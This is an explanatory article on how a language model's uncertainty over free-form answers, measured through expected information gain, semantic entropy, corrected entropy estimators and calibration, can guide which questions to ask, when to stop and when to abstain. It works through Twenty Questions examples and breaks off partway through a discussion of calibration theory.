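# Can a language model's uncertainty over open-ended answers guide decisions about what to ask and when to stop?

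## What does choosing a question by expected information require of the model?

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it by asking at most twenty yes-or-no questions. Good players start with a question whose answer is "yes" for about half of the possibilities, rather than a specific guess such as "Is it a penguin?", because twenty questions that each halve the possibilities are enough to identify one thing among 1,048,576.

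Many ordinary tasks have the same structure as the game. A doctor taking a history is looking for a diagnosis, and a travel agent has to find out what a customer means by "somewhere quiet". Developers now build such questioners from large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In all these cases, a hypothesis, θ, is a candidate value of what the questioner wants to find out, such as an animal, a diagnosis or a user's taste. The question is x, and the reply from the user or the world is y. The game has only two possible replies but no fixed list of hypotheses. In a conversation, both replies and hypotheses may be free text.

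The questioner must decide what to ask next, when to stop asking, and whether to answer or abstain. An old and exact method for choosing the next question is to calculate how much each available question would reduce uncertainty over the hypotheses, averaged over its possible replies, and ask the one with the largest average reduction. The calculation is simple but requires probabilities, which a language model can supply for almost anything that can be put into words.

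### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If "emperor" has probability 0.2 as the first token of an answer, and "penguin" has probability 0.9 after "emperor", then an answer that begins "emperor penguin" has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Long before language models, Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated English as a random process in which each symbol depends on the ones before it. Shannon produced imitation English by hand. He found a letter in a book, wrote down the letter after it, then turned to another page to look for that second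 letter, and so on. He gave up on longer contexts because the labour became enormous.

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of an exact string, not of its meaning. "Penguin", "a penguin" and "It's a penguin" each get a separate probability, and long answers get tiny ones even when the model is sure of their content. This causes much of the difficulty with free-form answers, which the model does not choose from a fixed list. It is hardly a problem for yes-or-no replies, where one can read off the probabilities of two tokens.

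In sampling, a program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities and appending it. Before each draw, the program adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 stay there when T is 1, move to 0.94 and 0.06 when T is 0.5, and move to 0.67 and 0.33 when T is 2. When T is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. The operator's choice of temperature therefore affects how often an answer appears in the samples, and so affects any measure of uncertainty computed from them.

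The type of model that supplies the probabilities also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text. A post-trained model, such as the assistants people use, is a base model trained further to follow instructions, please raters or solve tasks. Many of these models also use chain-of-thought reasoning, which means they write out intermediate steps before the answer. The probability of the answer then depends on the steps the model happened to write. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), post-training and chain-of-thought reasoning can both damage a base model's calibration.

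Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability are true. This is a property of a large collection of claims, so a model can be calibrated without being useful in any particular game. Suppose an answerer picks one of four animals, each equally often, and a model gives each animal 25% in every game, whatever the replies. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help identify the animal because its probabilities ignore the replies.

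### Entropy and expected information gain

To say that a reply reduces uncertainty, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Shannon supplied it. The entropy of a probability distribution is

H[p] = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. For n outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ n. That special case is enough to score a game with a known list of candidates, and *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) uses it in just this way: with N candidates left the uncertainty is log₂ N, so a reply that cuts 64 candidates to 16 has brought 6 − 4 = 2 bits.

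That is a score after the fact. A questioner has to choose before it has the reply, and so needs an average. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one, derived from Shannon's work, for choosing scientific experiments; it appears in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). The modern name is expected information gain, or EIG:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E H[p(θ|y;x)]

Here p(θ) is the current distribution over the hypotheses, p(θ|y;x) is the distribution after reply y to question x, and E is the average over replies, each weighted by its probability. The expected gain is the current uncertainty, measured as entropy, minus the uncertainty expected after the reply. A single reply can raise the entropy, as when someone nearly certain that an animal is a penguin hears that it has hooves. The average entropy after a reply is never higher than the current entropy, though, and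 *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, adds that the expected gain is zero only when the reply is independent of the hypothesis.

The same quantity has a second form:

EIG(x) = H[p(y;x)] − E H[p(y|θ;x)]

Now the average runs over hypotheses, and p(y|θ;x) is the probability of reply y if θ is the truth. The first term measures how unpredictable the reply is. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain for someone who already knew the answer. Only the difference can teach anything about θ. Both forms are averages of a single quantity, taken over all pairs of hypothesis and reply:

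log p(θ,y;x) − log p(θ) − log p(y;x)

This is positive when a hypothesis and a reply occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they occur together less often.

The two forms give the same value, but the first requires a full distribution over the hypotheses after every possible reply, while the second requires a distribution over the replies under every hypothesis. When the hypotheses are all the animals anyone might think of and the replies are "yes" and "no", the second is far easier to compute, because one can sample some animals, get the model's probability of "yes" for each, and average. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the second form in Twenty Questions because the set of hypotheses is too large to calculate its entropy directly. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing a language model's questions by EIG, also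 uses the second form.

The two forms agree only if all the probabilities come from one joint distribution over hypotheses and replies, which a language model is not guaranteed to have. Choudhury and colleagues point out that drawing a hypothesis first and then a reply given that hypothesis generally produces a different joint distribution from drawing a reply first and then a hypothesis given that reply.

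Both forms also need a set of candidate questions, because there are too many possible questions to score them all. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the model proposes up to fifteen yes-or-no questions that should split the current hypotheses about evenly, and the system uses the calculation to choose among them. After the reply, the system updates its distribution over hypotheses and repeats the process. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes this one-step-at-a-time procedure as the traditional approach, and usually a better one than fixing all the questions in advance.

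### A game with four animals

Suppose four equally likely animals remain: a penguin, a dolphin, an eagle and a horse. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The model has proposed three questions.

"Does it have hooves?" is clear, and it splits the animals 1 to 3. The reply is "yes" a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise it is "no", and three animals remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the EIG is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

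"Is it a strong swimmer?" splits the four animals 2 to 2, with "yes" expected for the penguin and the dolphin and "no" for the other two. But people disagree about what counts as a strong swimmer, and some would call a horse one. Suppose the answerer gives the expected answer 90% of the time. After a "yes", the penguin and the dolphin each have a probability of 45% and the other two have 5% each, so the remaining entropy is 1.47 bits. A "no" leaves the same entropy, so the EIG is 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits.

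"Would it rather drink tea than coffee?" has no true answer for any of the four animals, so the answerer tosses a coin. Each animal is as likely after the answer as before, so the question's expected information gain (EIG) is 0.

The second form gives the same results, with its two terms in view:

| Question | Entropy of the reply | Average entropy of the reply, given the animal | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
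| Does it have hooves? | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Is it a strong swimmer? | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Would it rather drink tea than coffee? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best of the three is the hooves question, in spite of its lopsided split. ("Is it a bird?" would have brought a full bit, the most that a yes-or-no reply can carry, but the model did not propose it.)

Without the last term, questions are chosen by the entropy of the reply alone, which puts the hooves question last and the coin toss in a tie for first. Choudhury and colleagues observe that most earlier attempts to choose a language model's questions by information dropped this term by assuming that each hypothesis fixes the reply. In their example, the questions are about a hidden celebrity. "Is this person European?" has a reply entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain for someone who knew who the celebrity was. For "Does this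 person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" the figures are 0.89 and 0.88. The reply entropies are close, but the first question has an expected information gain of 0.80 bits and the second only 0.01. Dropping the term also saves no calls to the model, since both terms come from the same calls.

Choosing questions by reply entropy alone is justified under some conditions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) proves that if hypotheses are equally likely and replies are always truthful, the best question among those with the same number of possible replies is the one that splits the hypotheses most evenly. The paper notes in a footnote that people sometimes reply wrongly or say "I don't know", but leaves this out of the model for simplicity. *Optimal experimental design* gives a more general condition: reply entropy is enough whenever the second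 term, which measures noise in the replies, is the same for every question. If the answerer were 90% reliable about hooves as well as about swimming, the hooves question would bring only 0.41 bits, and the even split would be the better choice. Equal noise across questions is a strong assumption in free conversation.

Besides keeping the term, the model needs an accurate estimate of the reliability that goes into it. If a model uses the correct formula but assigns the swimming question a reliability of 99% when the truth is 90%, it scores the question at 0.92 bits, above the 0.81 for hooves, and asks it, although the real gain is only 0.53 bits. The choice changes at a reliability of about 97%, so overestimating this one input by about seven percentage points is enough to make the model ask the less informative question.

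The same 0.92 appears in Shannon's analysis of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the receiver cannot tell which symbols are wrong. If the noise makes the output as random as a coin toss, half of the symbols still arrive correct, but the line transmits no information. A reply to a question is likewise a noisy signal about the hypothesis, so a reply that is usually right carries less information than its accuracy suggests.

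Rainforth and colleagues note that the method's effectiveness depends on how well the model matches the process that generates the data, and that a rule of thumb may do better where nobody can build an accurate model. Their warning concerns statistical models that a scientist designs for a purpose. It is more pressing for a language model, because nobody designed its probabilities about horses and swimming in that way.

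### What each decision needs

The system asks the question with the highest expected-information score, so errors in the scores do no harm as long as the best question still ranks first. For example, halving every score would not change the choice.

An error that leaves the ranking of questions correct can still ruin the decision to stop. Suppose a badly overconfident model puts 97% on the penguin and 1% on each of the other three animals, when all four are equally likely. It scores the hooves question at 0.08 bits, the swimming question at 0.05 and the tea question at 0. The order is right, so the system would choose the right question. But if its rule is to stop once no question scores above 0.1 bits, it asks nothing, answers "penguin", and is wrong three times out of four.

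The same error can make a system answer when it should abstain. A system that abstains compares the probability of its best answer with a threshold, say 90%, and declines to answer below it. Here the estimate is 97%, so the system answers, although the true probability is 25%. Stopping and abstaining both depend on the absolute level of an estimate, so ranking the questions correctly does not fix the error.

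A well-calibrated model can still fail to rank questions correctly, because calibration is an average over many cases and can hide the differences between them. Suppose two questions both split the animals 2 to 2, but replies to one are 99% reliable and replies to the other are 81% reliable. A model that assigns 90% to both is calibrated if the system asks them equally often, since the replies are right 90% of the time on average. Yet the first question is worth 0.92 bits and the second 0.30, while the model scores both at 0.53 and so cannot tell which is better to ask.

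When asking has a cost, choosing a question depends on the size of each EIG as well as the ranking. Kobalczyk and colleagues define the usefulness of a question as its EIG minus the expected cost of getting a reply. Halving every EIG while the costs stay the same can therefore change which question is most useful. Costs also raise the question of how much a bit is worth to the person who has to act, which is called the value of information. EIG was not designed to measure this. Lindley proposed it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

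In experiments with language models, too, asking good questions does not ensure stopping at the right time. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained models to play Twenty Questions with EIG as a reward. They call asking informative questions and recognising when one has enough information "two distinct skills", and they reward them separately because a high EIG on each turn does not show whether the game ends in a correct guess. In preliminary runs their model rarely made a specific guess, so they trained it first on outcomes alone and added the EIG reward afterwards.

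*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It tests models on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, with some of the necessary facts withheld. For most of the problems, it is known exactly which facts would settle the answer, so whether a model collected enough facts before answering can be checked separately from whether it answered correctly. The models, from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rarely failed to notice that something was missing, and classed only 0.6% of the incomplete logic problems as complete. But they misjudged how much was missing. When a logic problem lacked two facts, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, and across the problems they often answered before they had enough facts.

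In the Twenty Questions part of the same study, models whose questions had similar average EIG still differed considerably in how often they identified the target. Huang and colleagues then gave different models the same completed series of questions and replies and had each name the target. Stronger models did so more reliably, so part of the difference comes from how models use the replies rather than which questions they choose. The study's evidence on stopping is narrower, because its models were prompted to decide for themselves when to answer, and none computed an entropy and compared it with a threshold. A system that did so might stop at better moments if its entropy estimate were accurate.

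## How is uncertainty over free-form answers measured?

Calculating entropy requires a list of outcomes and a probability for each. But a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, not to the answers they express. Measuring uncertainty over free-form answers therefore requires deciding which strings express the same answer and allowing for answers that were not sampled.

### Strings and meanings

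Suppose a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris but words the answer in different ways. If it produces "Paris" half of the time, "It's Paris" a quarter of the time and "The capital is Paris" the rest of the time, the entropy over strings is 1.5 bits, even though the model has no uncertainty about the city.

Length normalisation is a common fix for the low probabilities of long strings. It replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, warn that this distorts the probabilities. They also point out a problem with how programs treat the end of an answer.

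In their example, someone asks where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. The model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8. After that word it stops with probability 0.6 and continues with "city" with probability 0.4. The complete answer "vatican" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, "vatican city" has 0.32, and other answers share the remaining 0.2. A program that does not count the stop as a token gives "vatican" 0.8, so the two answers add up to 1.12. If the program also normalises for length, "vatican city" rises to 0.57 and the total to 1.37. These scores are not probabilities, since they add up to more than 1, but they may still rank answers usefully.

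The correct figures, 0.48 and 0.32, are still probabilities of individual strings, and both strings give the same answer. The probability of that answer is at least their sum, 0.8, and it is higher if some of the remaining 0.2 belongs to other wordings of it.

### Semantic entropy

In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping strings by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, which they called semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kuhn, Gal and Jannik Kossen developed it further in *Nature* in 2024, with a version that needs no token probabilities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as sampling, clustering and estimation.

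Suppose the questioner in a game of Twenty Questions has learned that the animal is a bird. A program first samples several guesses from the model, typically ten at a temperature of 1. These might be "penguin", "a penguin", "It's a penguin", "Penguin!", "I think it's a penguin", "ostrich", "an ostrich", "emu", "a kiwi" and "Is it a puffin?". All ten strings are different, so the entropy of their frequencies is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

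The program then groups guesses that mean the same thing, putting two in the same semantic class if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. To test for entailment, Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, while the *Nature* paper used GPT-3.5. The program usually builds the classes greedily, comparing each new guess with one member of each existing class and starting a new class if none matches. Here it produces five classes, with 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 guesses.

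Finally, it computes the entropy over the classes. With class probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 1.96 bits.

Each class's probability here is its share of the sampled answers. The original version instead adds up the token-based probabilities of the strings in each class and rescales the sums so that they total one. McCabe and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical distributions on average, although the original should be more precise. The token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare answer turned up in a small sample. This comparison doesn't test whether either set of probabilities matches how often the answers are right.

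### What counts as the same answer

The strict test puts "penguin" and "emperor penguin" in different classes, because every emperor penguin is a penguin but not every penguin is an emperor penguin. If three of the five penguin guesses had been "emperor penguin", the entropy would have been 2.45 bits instead of 1.96, and the probability of the leading class would have dropped from 50% to 30%. The extra half a bit is real uncertainty in a game about species, but spurious in a game that accepts "penguin" as a correct guess. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues list such relations between general and specific answers among the problems that still need work.

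The semantic entropy of a model's answers therefore depends on the rule for deciding which answers count as the same. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, includes this rule explicitly in its definition. It gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are different text but the same answer. To sort answers into consistent classes, the rule must be transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. When a model judges pairs one at a time, its judgments may not be transitive, and the classes can then depend on the order in which a greedy algorithm processes the answers.

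McCabe and colleagues compared the entailment method's groupings with those of a person who sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 short questions by meaning. The method agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs of answers for questions where the person saw several meanings, and on about 89% where the person saw only one. In the second case, it wrongly separated about one pair in nine, which produced a measure of uncertainty where there was none.

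Computer code shows how much the grouping rule matters. Two programs can look completely different but do the same thing, or differ only in using "<" instead of "<=" and give different results. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) sampled programs from five models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, a language for querying databases. They took one main answer and ten further samples per problem. They grouped the programs once with the usual entailment model, which judges text, and once with a language model instructed to judge whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs.

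The entailment model put all eleven programs in a single class for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. For those problems the entropy was zero, the lowest possible value, whether or not the code worked. Bouchard and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each entropy separated wrong programs from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

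| Language | AUROC, grouped by text entailment | AUROC, grouped by judged behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |

The samples and the entropy formula were the same in both columns, and only the grouping changed. (The ranges in the middle column also cover a simpler score based on the number of classes.)

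The judge that decides whether programs behave alike also makes mistakes. Bouchard and colleagues checked it by running the Python and SQL programs. In 93–97% of the classes with more than one member, all the programs behaved alike in the tests, so the judge rarely grouped different programs together. It more often separated equivalent programs, leaving 10–18% of the Python programs, and possibly as many as 45% of the SQL programs, outside the main group of their equivalents. Bouchard and colleagues call this error conservative. It inflates the entropy, which did little harm to the ranking of answers but would make a system that abstains above a fixed entropy abstain too often.

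One can also group programs without a judge by running them. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) puts two programs in the same class if they give identical outputs on a set of test inputs, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) groups programs in the same way, treats the type of error as the output when a program crashes, and adds a measure of how far apart the classes are. The grouping depends on the choice of inputs, so two sorting programs that differ only on an empty list count as different answers only if the test inputs include an empty list. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) instead uses symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of specific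 input values.

For a system that asks questions, the right rule for grouping answers depends on the decision being made. If two diagnoses lead to the same treatment, it may make sense to count them as one hypothesis. A general-purpose entailment model has no information about which diagnoses share a treatment.

### Long answers

Grouping works best when answers are a few words long. The more an answer contains, the less likely another answer is to entail all of it. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the length of a model's answers and the number of classes on a standard set of reading questions. Once every answer has its own class, the frequency version of semantic entropy is always at its maximum, so ten summaries that differ in one detail each get the same score, 3.32 bits, as ten summaries of different events.

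Their alternative drops the classes and uses graded similarity. For n answers, with f(i,j) as the similarity of answers i and j, the score is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i,j)/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the closest answers dominate. The inner sum is large for an answer with near neighbours, so a tight cluster of answers gets a low score and scattered answers get a high one. If f is set to τ log(1/n) for two answers in the same class and to minus infinity otherwise, the formula turns back into semantic entropy. On question answering, summarisation and translation, the graded version separated good outputs from bad ones better than semantic entropy did.

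However, the score no longer has a unit. If similarity runs from 0 to 1 and τ is 1, ten identical answers score −3.30 and ten answers with nothing in common score −2.46. These scores can be used to tell which of two sets of answers is more scattered, but not to calculate how many bits of information a question would provide or to apply a rule such as stopping below half a bit. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their method to single sentences.

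Researchers usually break biographies and other long texts into small claims and score each one. A simple method samples several texts and counts how many support each claim. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) reports that this count reached an average score of 0.83 at telling true claims from false ones in biographies, against 0.62–0.65 for three methods based on token probabilities.

But support from other samples can mislead in a long text, because every sentence depends on the ones before it. Fan and colleagues give the case of a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life to match. The sampled biographies resemble each other, yet when the model has to name the profession in a fresh session, its answers vary. Their method exploits this. It turns each claim into up to three short questions, has the model answer them without the original text in view, and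 measures how far the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. Across five models, average agreement on biographies, many of them of little-known people, ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. On better-known topics it ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. (A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, in a fresh session or not.)

Claim-by-claim scores show which sentences to doubt, but they do not provide the distribution over hypotheses needed to calculate expected information gain (EIG). If the hypotheses are diagnoses, the practical way to get that distribution is to extract the diagnosis from each sampled text, ignore the rest of the text, and group the diagnoses that match.

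### Answers missing from the sample

Even with perfect grouping, ten samples represent a broad distribution poorly. The standard entropy estimate, called the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and it is too low on average. For example, if two answers are equally likely, the true entropy is 1 bit. With two samples, half of the time they differ and the estimate is 1 bit, and half of the time they agree and it is 0, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits.

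More samples reduce the bias, but each requires another call to the model and further comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy by using Bayesian estimation. Ten samples can miss a class even when there are only five. McCabe and colleagues calculate that if the class probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the rarest of five classes should appear less than once, on average, in ten draws.

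Ecologists have long had the same problem, since a net full of insects never holds every species in the forest. The quantity they estimate is sample coverage, which here means the total probability of the classes that have appeared at least once. (Coverage in conformal prediction is something else.) The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is

coverage = 1 − f₁/n

where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. The reasoning is to remove each sample in turn and check whether its class still appears among the others. In the sample of ten birds, that fails for the emu, the kiwi and the puffin. The estimated coverage is therefore 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, and the next guess has an estimated 30% chance of being a bird not yet on the list.

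McCabe and colleagues define coverage differently, as the share of all classes that have appeared. They divide the five observed classes by 0.7 to estimate a total of 7.1. This is right only if the missing classes are as probable, on average, as the ones in the sample. Missing classes are usually rarer, so the true total is probably higher.

In 2003, Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen used the Good–Turing estimate to correct the plug-in entropy in two ways. Their formula first multiplies every observed frequency by the coverage, because any missing classes must have some of the probability. It then divides each class's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a class of that probability would appear in the sample. An observed class that had only an even chance of appearing counts double, because there is probably another like it that did not appear.

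For the ten birds, in bits:

| Class | Frequency | Frequency × 0.7 | Chance of appearing in ten draws | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Ostrich | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Emu, kiwi, puffin (each) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The total is 2.61 bits, against 1.96 for the plug-in. Most of the increase comes from the three birds that appeared once.

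The correction can also overshoot. Suppose the model would say "penguin" 99% of the time and "ostrich" 1% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.08 bits. If "ostrich" appears once in ten samples, the plug-in estimate is 0.47 bits and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.76. If all ten samples fall into different classes, the estimated coverage is zero and the Chao–Shen formula is undefined.

McCabe and colleagues tested how much this matters for language models. They used five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. For each question they computed semantic entropy from 100 samples, with token probabilities, and treated it as the truth. They then checked how closely the entropy from ten samples came to it. On average the plug-in fell short. They also tried a correction of their own, which follows Chao–Shen but estimates the number of classes partly from the graded entailment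 scores between answers. Averaged over the five models, the mean squared errors with ten samples were:

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | McCabe and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (one correct answer) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (one correct answer) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (many correct answers, such as "Name a continent") | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical, up to 15 reference answers) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

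The corrections help most where the plug-in estimate is worst, but substantial errors remain. The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so it is probably somewhat too low as well. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that, well before the hundredth sample, each further batch of ten added little information.

Two newer estimators are more elaborate. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) assume a value for the missing probability, shrink the observed frequencies to make room for it, and spread it evenly over an estimated number of unseen classes. They then calculate how much probability ten draws from that distribution would miss on average, and keep the assumed value that matches the result. In simulations with ten samples from 72 known distributions, this method had the lowest average error in all eight families of distribution when there were more classes than samples. *Mind the Unseen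 Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a Good–Turing estimate with a count based on the similarity of answers. Its estimates differed from the number of classes found in 100 samples by 2.9 on average with five samples and 3.0 with ten, compared with 4.2 and 3.7 for a plain count of classes.

A more accurate estimate does not always detect wrong answers better. With five samples, the method of Pan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.67 for plug-in entropy. With ten, its AUROC was slightly lower than the plug-in's, 0.69 against 0.70, although its count of classes was still more accurate. In McCabe and Huang's tests on five language models, SENECA and four other alternatives to the plug-in scored within 0.001 of each other. Detecting errors only requires ranking the entropies correctly, and a bias that lowers them all by a similar amount does not change the ranking.

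No correction helps when every sample agrees. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, ten samples will all be the same in 60% of cases. The plug-in, Chao–Shen and SENECA estimates are then all zero, while the true entropy is 0.29 bits. This matters when a questioner is deciding whether to stop, because it treats unanimous samples as the signal to do so.

Token probabilities can partly address this problem. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues add up the probabilities of the distinct strings in the sample, including the probability of the stop token, and subtract the total from 1 to measure uncertainty. In the Vatican example, the remainder is 0.2. On 500 trivia questions, this measure detected wrong answers about as well as the entropy over strings, and it worked even with a single sample. However, the remainder is the probability of all unseen strings, some of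 which are just other ways to say "vatican", so it shows that the sample is incomplete but not whether any meaning is missing. Conformal prediction instead uses labelled examples to deal with unseen answers.

### When one estimate is subtracted from another

EIG is the difference between two entropies, and a bias in both cancels only if it is the same size in each. The bias depends on the number of classes relative to the number of samples, and a good question changes that ratio.

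In McCabe and Huang's simulations with ten samples from equally likely classes, the plug-in estimator's typical error was 0.33 nats (0.48 bits) when there were at most ten classes and 1.39 nats (2.01 bits) when there were twenty to fifty.

Suppose 32 animals are equally likely and a clear yes-or-no question splits them in half. The question's expected information gain (EIG) is 5 − 4 = 1 bit. If a system draws ten guesses before the reply and ten after it, its plug-in entropies average 3.05 and 2.81 bits, so it estimates a gain of 0.24 bits. Later in the game, a question that cuts four animals to two also has an EIG of 1 bit, but the entropies average 1.75 and 0.92 bits, and the estimated gain is 0.83 bits. A rule that stops asking when no question has an estimated gain above 0.3 bits would stop at the start of the game, with 32 animals still possible.

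The ranking of questions is less affected, because the entropy before the reply is the same for every question and its error cancels in the comparison, leaving only the error in the expected entropy after the reply. A question that splits the 32 animals 8 to 24 has an EIG of 0.81 bits, clearly less than the even split. But it leaves more animals on average, so the plug-in estimator underestimates the remaining entropy by more, which makes the question look better than it is relative to the even split. Its estimated gain is 0.23 bits, compared with 0.24 for the even split. If two of ten guesses name the same animal instead of all ten being different, the estimated entropy changes by 0.2 bits, so in practice the system could not tell the two questions apart.

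The bias can also make the estimate of EIG too high. In its second form, EIG is the entropy of the reply minus the average entropy of the reply when the hypothesis is known. Suppose the question is "What is its favourite drink?" and the reply is equally likely to be any of sixteen drinks, whatever the animal. The reply then gives no information about the animal, so the true EIG is zero. A system might take ten animals, sample ten replies for each, and pool all 100 replies to estimate the first term. That estimate is about 3.89 bits, close to the true value of 4. The second term is estimated from only ten replies per animal and averages 2.81 bits. The estimated EIG is therefore about 1.1 bits, more than any yes-or-no question can provide. If the system had also used ten replies for the first term, the two errors would have cancelled on average, but only because the replies to this question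 have the same distribution whether or not the animal is known.

Better estimators reduce the imbalance. In the same simulations, SENECA's typical errors for equally likely classes were 0.36 bits with few classes and 0.71 bits with many, a difference of about a third of a bit instead of a bit and a half. That is still more than the difference in entropy between the even split and the 8-to-24 split. McCabe and Huang also tested estimates of single entropies, not of differences between them.

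## Do the measured probabilities match how often the answers are right?

A better estimator measures the entropy of the model's answers more accurately, but those answers can still be wrong. If a model names a penguin in 70% of its samples, the animal may be a penguin in 70% of such games, or in only 40%. Finding out requires comparing the model's probabilities with the correct answers to many questions.

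*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues at Apple, compares models' measured probabilities with how often their free-form answers are right, on a large scale. It also offers an explanation of why some models should be calibrated and others not.

### Calibration of the top answer

Nakkiran and colleagues group answers with a function B, which takes a question and a text and returns a class. B usually groups answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, but the theory allows any rule, and a model may be calibrated under one rule but not another.

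The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The model is confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value of c,

P(top class is correct | confidence is c) = c

### Why training on tokens might be enough

Developers train a base model to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. This loss doesn't explicitly involve meanings, so it is surprising that a base model should be calibrated over them.

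The explanation starts with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that where a model is 70% confident, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers the confidence to 60%. The different wordings of each answer keep their relative probabilities, and the average log loss on these questions falls by 0.03 bits, so training has missed a simple improvement.

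The main theorem generalises this example to every adjustment that multiplies the probabilities of the strings in the top class by a factor depending only on the confidence. For any model, any B and any set of questions, the model is perfectly confidence-calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would lower its average log loss. The example shows why a miscalibrated model can be improved. Conversely, if the top answer is right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, moving the confidence to any other value raises the average loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version for models that are only approximately calibrated.

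That much is proved, but it doesn't show that any real model is calibrated. Showing that requires two more steps, which have only partial support.

One assumption is that training finds every easily learned adjustment that would reduce the loss. Earlier theorems establish something similar for idealised training that always finds the best network of a given size, but real training isn't guaranteed to find it.

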